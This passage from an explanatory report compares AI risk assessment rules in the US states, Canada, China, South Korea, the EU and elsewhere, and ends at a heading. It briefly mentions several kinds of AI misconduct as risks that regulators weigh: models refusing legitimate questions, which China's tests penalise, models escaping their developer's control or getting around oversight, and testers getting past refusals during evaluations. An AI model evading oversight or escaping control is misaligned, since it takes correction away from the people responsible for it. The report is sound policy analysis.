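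These rights would help a nurse whose file contained the wrong employment dates. They would do less for a nurse with a real career gap, because her dates are correct and the law excludes scores and predictions from the right to correction. The 2024 act would have required the hospital to give her the principal reasons for the rejection. The new law requires only a description of the decision and of the program's role, so she may never learn that the gap counted against her. The attorney general must adopt rules on these explanations by 1 January 2027, and those rules could require more detail.

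Enforcement looks limited. If a company can fix a violation, it gets 60 days to do so before the attorney general may sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would require 0.4 of a full-time position.

The new law does strengthen one other incentive, the threat of liability. In lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and neither company can any longer use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other. A supplier that can no longer make the hospital pay for its mistakes has a reason to test for them, even though no statute requires it to. In Steven Shavell's terms, Colorado has moved from regulation before harm occurs towards liability afterwards. Holland & Knight (2026) advise clients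 to review their contracts with AI suppliers at once.

### California's risk assessments

California's risk assessment requirement comes from its consumer privacy act, which directs the California Privacy Protection Agency to require assessments from businesses whose use of personal information seriously threatens people's privacy. The act protects job applicants and employees as well as customers.

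Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) lists six kinds of processing that trigger a risk assessment. Three are selling or sharing personal information, handling sensitive information, and using automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The other three are profiling workers, students and applicants through systematic observation, drawing inferences about people from their presence in a sensitive place, and using personal information to train certain systems. For example, a for-profit hospital company in Los Angeles that uses a program to choose which nurses to interview would need an assessment.

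The company must state a specific purpose for processing the data. Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for When and How a Business Must Conduct Risk Assessments* gives "to improve our services" as an example that is too vague. The report must set out which data the company uses, roughly how many people it affects and which outside firms receive the data. For an automated decision, it must also explain the program's logic, including its assumptions and limitations, and how the company uses the output. The company must then identify the benefits, the negative impacts and the causes of those impacts. The person who decides whether the processing goes ahead must take part in the assessment.

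The statute calls for weighing the benefits to the business, the consumer, other stakeholders and the public against the risks. National Law Review describes the stated goal as restricting or prohibiting processing whose risks outweigh its benefits. The rules provide no common scale for this comparison. Suppose the company receives 40,000 applications a year and the program saves ten minutes on each, at $45 an hour, for a total saving of $300,000. If the program wrongly rejects one applicant in a hundred, as in the earlier nursing example, it wrongly rejects 400 people. The company's own managers then decide whether saving $750 per wrongful rejection justifies using the program.

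The deadlines depend on when the processing began:

| Processing or duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New processing, from 1 January 2026 | Assess before starting |
| Processing that began before 2026 | Assess by 31 December 2027 |
| Filing for assessments done in 2026 and 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
| Review of a completed assessment | At least every three years |
| Update after a material change | Within 45 days |

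The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives the start and filing dates. BCLP's *Risk Assessments Under the CCPA* gives the deadline for older processing, as does Alston & Bird (2026). According to Kegler Brown, a change is material if it creates new harms, makes known harms more likely or worse, or weakens a safeguard. If the hospital company stopped having a recruiter reread the files, it would have to update its assessment, but it could do so up to 45 days after making the change.

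A member of executive management must certify the filing under penalty of perjury, according to LexBlog. Ogletree Deakins says the filing includes a contact person, the period covered and the number of assessments. The agency or the state attorney general can demand the full reports, which the business must produce within 30 days. The certification shows only that the company did the assessments, not that it did them well.

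The same regulations are much stricter about cybersecurity than about risk assessments. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) requires an annual cybersecurity audit by an independent professional, who may be an employee but must be free from management's influence. The auditor may not base findings mainly on management's statements. The risk assessment rules let a business judge its own processing, although it is no easier to judge whether an algorithm treats people fairly than whether a company encrypts its files.

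Business groups opposed the draft rules. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the California Privacy Protection Agency was exceeding its authority and that the draft conflicted with existing rights and exemptions. Another comment, summarised in the agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, warned that the definition of automated technology could cover hiring platforms, inventory systems and software that calculates routine bonuses. The objection about authority is weak for the assessments, which the statute orders the agency to require, but more plausible for the detailed rules on automated decisions, where the agency had more discretion.

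### Federal agencies' own AI

On 3 April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget sent federal agencies memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Most of it urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can count as high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. The memorandum excludes national security systems, and the safeguards do not bind the intelligence agencies.

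Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency had to test it in a way that reflected expected real-world outcomes. If the agency could not see the code or the model, it had to test the system another way, for instance by sending it queries and studying the answers. A federal veterans' hospital that bought the nurse-ranking program could run the career-gap test this way without the supplier's help.

Before deployment, the agency also had to complete an impact assessment that compared the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, examined whether the data suited the purpose, and considered how using the AI, or not using it, would affect privacy and civil rights. The memorandum set the baseline for the comparison, while the EU's Article 9 leaves that choice to the developer.

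Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices, and had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. Small, time-limited pilots were exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency had to publish a summary of each waiver, along with a compliance plan and a yearly inventory of its AI uses. The memorandum gives outsiders no right to challenge a waiver.

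The administration that moved against Colorado's act kept impact assessments for its own agencies. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, the memorandum merged the Biden administration's separate classes for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. Much of the rest of the earlier policy carried over. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, saw a growing consensus on good practice in the federal workforce. That consensus apparently did not extend to imposing similar duties on private companies.

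### Assess in advance, or inform and allow appeal

An example shows the difference between the two state approaches. Suppose 10,000 nurses apply to the Denver hospital, 1,000 of them have career gaps, and the program wrongly puts half of those 1,000 at the bottom of the list. The hospital rejects all 500. Under Colorado's new law, each should receive an explanation. If one in ten asks for a review and every review succeeds, 50 nurses get another chance and the other 450 remain rejected. Because the reviewers see one file at a time, they may never notice that the program is wrongly ranking nurses with career gaps at the bottom.

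An assessment before launch could have protected all 500 if it had found the pattern. If the hospital had reported no known risks because it had not looked for any, the assessment would have protected no one and might have helped the hospital in court. The value of assessing in advance therefore depends on whether companies test seriously, and neither Colorado's old act nor California's rules require an outside check. Appeals catch mistakes that no assessment would predict, such as a program confusing two applicants with the same name.

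A state can require both risk assessments and rights for the people affected. Colorado's 2024 act did, giving people rights to an explanation, to correct their data and to appeal. California will require both from 1 January 2027, when businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must start to comply with rules on individual rights. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) describes these as rights to access information about the technology and to opt out of it. The main argument against combining the two in Colorado was the cost to business. Nobody can weigh that cost against results yet, because Colorado's attorney general first reports on enforcement in January 2028 and California's first filings are due that April.

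## How do Canada, China, South Korea and other countries assess AI risk?

Canadian federal departments assess their decision systems with a scored questionnaire, and the score determines which safeguards they must add. In China, companies must test generative AI services and file an assessment with the government before the public can use them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to manage the risks of certain systems but only asks them to try to assess the impact on people's rights. Brazil, Vietnam and the Council of Europe combine some of these elements in other ways.

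### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system, from simple rules to neural networks, that makes or supports a federal administrative decision about a client. New systems have had to comply since April 2020. The directive doesn't bind private companies, and a bill that would have regulated them lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

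A department must fill in the questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it starts to design a system. It must do so again before launch, to check that the answers still describe what it built, and then publish the result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
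|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

A federal department that wanted to use the nurse-ranking program to hire clinic staff would have to answer the questions set out in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). It would have to say whether the algorithm is a trade secret, how long the effects of a decision could last and whether they are reversible. It would also have to say whether it has checked for variables that could be proxies for a protected characteristic and, if it has not, explain why. This question addresses the program's hazard almost directly, because a career gap can be a proxy for sex.

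In the questions about test results, the department reports whether it found differences between groups and whether it considers them justified. The questions don't limit how large a difference may be. The score therefore reflects the stakes and how the department built the system, but does not include an error rate.

The instructions also include a strange rule that a department should choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. On questions about risk, a department that never investigated a problem can therefore get fewer points than one that investigated and found it. For some questions, such as whether the training data represents the people the system serves, the department can answer "unsure" and is asked to explain, which at least records that it doesn't know.

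### From points to levels

The department's score out of 169, converted to a percentage, places the system in one of four levels. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25 per cent, Level II (moderate) from 26 to 50, Level III (high) from 51 to 75, and Level IV (very high) from 76 to 100.

Because the tool adds up points from unrelated areas, a severe effect on people cannot by itself put a system in a high level. A system with the maximum score in both the impact and decision areas and no points elsewhere would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, which would put it in Level II. Any real system would score some points elsewhere, but the example shows how much the level depends on matters such as who collected the data.

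The other 41 questions concern safeguards and are worth up to 77 points. They cover consultations, data quality, audit trails, ways to challenge a decision, and privacy. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of these points, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. Otherwise, it deducts nothing.

Suppose the nurse-ranking program gets 95 of the 169 risk points, which is 56 per cent and Level III. The department needs at least 62 of the 77 safeguard points to reach the 80 per cent threshold, and with 61 the program stays in Level III. Reaching the threshold lowers its score to 95 × 0.85, or 80.75 points, which is 48 per cent and Level II. (If the deduction meant 15 percentage points, the result would be 41 per cent, also Level II.) The deduction is the same whether or not the safeguards address the program's main fault, and a department could earn most of the points without dealing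 with career gaps.

What the lower level changes can be seen in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft for amendments that the government adopted in June 2025. The main requirements in the draft were:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
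| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, after a refusal | Individual, after a refusal | Individual, after a refusal |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of department | Treasury Board |

For the nurses, the extra point for safeguards would mean that a human no longer has to make the final decision. A department that earns the deduction for its safeguards can therefore drop what is probably the most important one. Human review does not always work, but the recruiter's check caught most of the wrong rankings in the earlier hospital example.

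Applying the safeguards that a level requires does not lower the level. A department can change the level only by completing a new assessment with updated information.

### How well the scoring works

Departments score their own systems, and from Level II upwards outside experts check the answers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells these reviewers to confirm the level first and to stop if they find discrepancies that need discussion. Level I systems need no review, so a department that wrongly scores its system as Level I avoids the review that might have caught the mistake.

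The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes a machine-learning tool for managing the workload of recalculating benefit claims. The tool scored 30 points on an older version of the scale, which put it in Level I, so it needed no peer review and the department did not have to tell claimants it was using the tool. The 2024 draft extended the notice requirement to Level I, but not the peer review requirement.

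*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect. Nearly half concerned the immigration department. Kaye warns that people can misread the assessments' scores, especially when the documentation is thin. Benoit Deshaies, a Treasury Board official who oversees the process, told her that the quality had improved but remained uneven. IT departments, whose staff might know little about law or human rights, had often run the early assessments.

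Publishing the assessments has nonetheless helped people outside government. William Tao, an immigration lawyer who had criticised the process, found an unusually detailed document alongside the assessment of a tool for sorting work permit applications. Kaye says the document helped lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the department categorised applicants. It would have been hard for Tao's clients to learn this from their own refusals.

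### China's tests before public release

China regulates generative AI through the Interim Measures of 2023, which apply to services offered to the public but not to models that a company develops and uses only internally. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as practically any public chatbot could, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews this material before a new service launches, and it has accepted hundreds of services.

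The detailed requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers training data, the model and safety measures. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, written about an earlier draft, says such documents support the Interim Measures with more specific and practical requirements.

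The Chinese method sets numerical thresholds, whereas the EU's Article 9 lets developers choose their own. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions reports the thresholds for the two refusal tests below. The thresholds for general output come from TC260-003, the February 2024 technical document from which the standard developed.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
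| Questions the service should refuse | At least 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Legitimate questions | At least 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| General output | At least 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |

The test of legitimate questions stops a chatbot from passing by refusing everything, which would earn a perfect score on the first test. Under TC260-003, these questions include ones about China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender, age and health, so a service cannot pass by avoiding every sensitive subject.

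The general test covers 31 categories of risk. Seventeen concern political and social content, such as inciting subversion or promoting violence, or discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and similar traits. The rest include commercial wrongdoing, violations of privacy and other personal rights, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. Providers must also keep a library of banned keywords for the same 17 categories. TC260-003 set the minimum at 10,000 entries and told providers not to use a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of its content was illegal or harmful.

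### What a pass means

A service passes the first test if it refuses at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions. Every failure to refuse counts equally, whether the request was for an insult about people from another province or for instructions to make a bomb.

Chance also plays a part. Suppose a service really answers 7 per cent of forbidden questions, which is more than the limit allows. In a random sample of 300 it would answer 21 on average, but about one time in ten it would answer 15 or fewer and pass. A provider that kept drawing new samples after each failure would probably pass before long. The provider also builds the question bank, so it could train the model on the very questions it will face. (Whether a good test result predicts behaviour in real use is a wider problem, which a later section covers.)

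The marks are of little use for judging how a model makes decisions about people. A chatbot that never made a sexist remark could pass the test and still rank nurses with career gaps at the bottom, because the test looks for discriminatory content and does not compare the scores the chatbot gives men and women. A refusal rate also does not show how much a model could help with a biological attack if someone bypassed its refusals, or what it might do as an agent with access to other computers.

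The pass marks have limited legal force. A "GB/T" standard is recommended, not mandatory, and this one's contents page lists the assessment method as an informative annex, meaning it is for reference. But Tech Jack Solutions notes that regulators refer to such standards when they enforce the rules, so ignoring them would be a considerable risk for a provider. In the introduction to its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures, because its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models rapidly.

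China still had no general AI law in early December 2026. An amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but does not give companies a procedure to follow. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with capability thresholds set in advance. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei are among the listed contributors, but the report does not represent the position of any company or country.

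### South Korea's Basic Act

South Korea's law covers both decision systems and the most powerful models. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain fields. These include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, school assessment, hiring and loans. The list resembles the EU's high-risk uses and, as in the EU, companies must check in advance whether it covers their system. A company that is unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to decide.

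A business that offers high-impact AI must have plans for managing risks and protecting users. It must have people supervise the system and keep documents that show what it did. It must also be able to explain the system's results and main criteria, as far as technically feasible. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed over 40 regulatory documents, including the South Korean Act and several Chinese measures, and found that regulations often describe the structure of a risk assessment in detail but give too little guidance on how to carry one out.

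Two other duties require only effort. Under Article 35, a business "shall endeavour" to assess the impact on people's basic rights before it offers a product or service that uses high-impact AI. Under Article 30, it must also endeavour to obtain safety certification. A company that skipped the impact assessment because it was too expensive would be hard to prosecute. It might still lose government customers, because public bodies must give priority to products whose suppliers have done the assessment. This incentive is much weaker for a firm that sells only to private employers than for one that sells to state hospitals.

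The nurses in the earlier examples may fall outside much of this protection, because the duties apply to businesses that develop AI or provide AI-based products and services. A hospital in Seoul that bought the ranking program for its own hiring would probably count as a "user", without a provider's duties. South Korean civil society groups have criticised this gap, because only the hospital knows who applied and whom it rejected. The EU's Article 27 at least requires some organisations that use such systems to carry out an assessment.

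The Act sets duties for the most powerful models based on computing power. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of cumulative training compute and adds criteria on how advanced the technology is and how widely it could affect people. A developer whose model meets these criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. These duties are mandatory, unlike the impact assessment, but the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or require the ministry's approval before release.

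The penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, or disobeying a government order to stop or correct a violation. A company without a risk management plan would therefore face a fine only if it ignored such an order. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until 22 January 2027, so that companies can adjust. It is therefore too early to judge whether the duties change what companies do.

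### Brazil and Vietnam

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, but it is not yet law. The Senate's version would require an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, and would make the conclusions public, subject to trade secrets. Fines could reach 50 million reais or 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil for each violation. On paper, the bill would give rejected applicants more information than Colorado's 2024 act and give companies a stronger reason to comply than South Korea's law.

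Vietnam passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers must classify each system as high, medium or low risk before use, and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of any that are high or medium risk. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment. If a system is on a list drawn up by the prime minister, an outside body must certify the result. Providers of other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it. Providers of systems already in use generally have until 1 March 2027 to comply, but those in health, education and finance have until 1 September 2027.

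### The Council of Europe's convention and HUDERIA

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. Article 16 requires countries that join to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. Countries may choose how to apply these obligations to private companies, and the treaty does not set pass marks or risk levels. A signature alone does not bind a country. The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

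In November 2024, the Council's AI committee adopted HUDERIA, a voluntary assessment method to go with the treaty. Countries can meet their obligations in other ways. Assessors first analyze the context to decide whether a system needs a full assessment and how thorough it should be. They then consult the people the system may affect, estimate the risks to their rights, and plan how to reduce or remedy those risks. They repeat the work as the system or its surroundings change.

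Under HUDERIA, the seriousness of a harm depends on how badly it affects each person, how many people it affects, how far they can recover, and how likely it is. A hospital that followed the method would talk to nurses with career gaps before buying the ranking program. It might learn that many of them apply to only one hospital within reach of their children's school. A rejection would then do more harm than the hospital had assumed, and no test of the program would have revealed this.

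## What must developers of frontier models assess before release?

The EU and three US states have duties similar to South Korea's for very large models. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. California's law on catastrophic risks has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All of these laws let the developer choose how to test its model and how much risk to accept, and then hold it to those choices.

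Suppose a company in San Francisco has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and plans to sell access to it in Europe and the United States. Early tests show it gives good advice on growing viruses in a laboratory. Vaccine researchers would welcome this advice, but it could also help someone make a biological weapon.

### Which models the EU covers

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

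Under a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 1.8 × 10²⁵. That is above the EU's threshold but less than a fifth of the 10²⁶ that the American states use.

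The developer can calculate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. But compute is only a rough guide to ability, because better training methods produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk.

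Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The article doesn't list any tests or set an acceptable level of risk.

The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out the details. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, and it was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, while other developers must show this another way. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code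 created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, but it still has to comply with Article 55.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will identify, judge and reduce systemic risks, and gives a copy to the Commission's AI Office. It then applies the framework to each model. The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine:

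- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more severe
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. The assessment would cover widespread bias in hiring programs, for example, only if the developer thought of it.

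For each risk, the developer writes scenarios and gathers information from outside the model, such as research papers and past incidents. One scenario might involve a person with basic laboratory training whose virus cultures keep dying. To test whether the model could help this person, the developer could give it records of failed experiments and count how often it finds the mistake. The testers must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, so if the model refuses to discuss viruses, they have to get past the refusal. The developer also builds a risk model, which traces the steps from the model's output to the harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, in either numbers or words.

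The developer must then set an acceptance criterion for each of the four named risks. This requires measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must apply the tiers with a safety margin that allows for weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that fail. In a hypothetical case, a company sets a tier at finding the mistake in 70 per cent of failed experiments, about as often as a trained virologist does. Its model finds the mistake in 64 per cent. After earlier releases, users got scores up to eight points higher than the company's own testers had, so the company uses a margin of eight points. That brings the model's score to 72 per cent, so the company must treat the model as having reached the tier and add the safeguards that go with it.

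The Code doesn't set the tier or the margin, but it commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which Article 55 does not expressly require. If the risks aren't acceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess it again.

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code goes further than the Act here. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments, points out that the Act itself does not require outside evaluation and that the idea is controversial in Europe too.

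Before release, the developer writes a model report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins the developer used, and under what conditions the explanation would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did. The report is due by the day of release, but a developer acting in good faith may send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The public could therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before officials see the full test results. Signatories must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

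The Code also requires each signatory to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these duties, concentrates on this division of roles because companies most need clarification there. The division matters because a manager with a launch date to meet is badly placed to judge whether 64 per cent is close enough to 70 per cent to be a concern.

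### Three state laws from one template

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned a report from experts. SB 53 follows that report. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

New York's law also became milder. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omits this prohibition and repeats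 most of SB 53 word for word. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that its definitions and thresholds are close to those in the California and New York laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives summaries on internal use | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
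| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Up to $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and in California and New York the count explicitly includes later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue would not qualify. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements. But the main penalty clauses in California and New York mention only large developers, so it is unclear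 what would happen to a smaller one that published nothing.

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations can go out of date. A developer that matched the San Francisco model's abilities with half the compute would be right at the threshold, and with slightly less, SB 53 would not cover it. The law therefore requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

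### What counts as catastrophic

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

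- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- it escapes the control of its developer or user

The company's virus-growing model clearly raises the first possibility. However, the definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The company could point to textbooks that contain every fact in the model's answers. But an attacker whose cultures keep dying needs to find the one fact that explains the failure, and a textbook doesn't do that for him. Whether the exclusion applies would therefore depend on how a court interpreted "substantially similar".

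The definition requires a forecast about a single incident. A model that helped thousands of criminals steal small amounts could do more than $1 billion of damage without any one incident coming near that amount. The draft federal bill discussed in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* leaves out the words "single incident", so it could cover such damage.

### What developers must publish

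A large developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company sets and checks capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also describe the safeguards the company applies as a result, how the company uses outside assessors and protects the model from theft, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

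The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may include it in the longer "system card" that many already publish with a new model. Because the report can come out with the model, outsiders may first read about the virus tests on launch day. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must generally describe and justify what it removed, and keep the full text for five years.

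In Europe, the AI Office gets a detailed report that the public mostly cannot read. The American report is public but need only contain summaries, and no Californian official routinely receives the full assessment of a released model.

None of the published duties sets a standard that a model must meet before release. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The statute doesn't require the company to withhold a model that fails the company's own test, although the company may promise to do so in its framework.

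### Models used only inside the company

A company can use a new model for its own research and programming before it sells access, or without ever selling access. Outsiders can't misuse such a model unless they steal it, but it could still damage systems or escape its developer's control. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

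Every three months, large developers in California must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. A company may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. In New York, the state's own office has to agree to the alternative. Illinois also requires regular summaries, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The California and New York summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws.

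If the San Francisco company kept its model for its own staff, it would owe California these summaries but no transparency report, and the public might not learn that the model existed. The duty to send summaries covers "any" assessment the company has made but doesn't specify what an assessment must contain, so a company that described a minimal procedure in its framework could follow it and send in equally minimal summaries. EU law provides less oversight in this situation. A recital to the AI Act suggests that the duties for general-purpose models don't apply to a model used only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

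### Penalties and the Illinois audit

In California, only the attorney general can sue. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a false or misleading statement, or not following its own framework. The limit is $1 million per violation. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for general-purpose models, which would be $600 million for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws do not clearly cap penalties per day for a continuing violation, so fines could add up.

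New York also prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers owners, addresses and contact people, but not the model's risks. The new office charges these developers for its running costs.

A bigger difficulty is detecting when a company has broken its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. If the San Francisco company promised to test its model on 300 failed experiments and used only 30, a reader of the summary might never know.

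An auditor with access to the test records could find out. In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed that duty from the final text, according to CSIS. New York dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition. Illinois kept one, and from 1 January 2028 large developers there must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

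A compliance audit can establish that the company ran the 300 tests it promised, but not necessarily that 300 tests were enough or that 70 per cent was a sensible limit. The federal draft would also have auditors judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. It would license the auditors too, which Illinois doesn't do.

### Holding developers to their own rules

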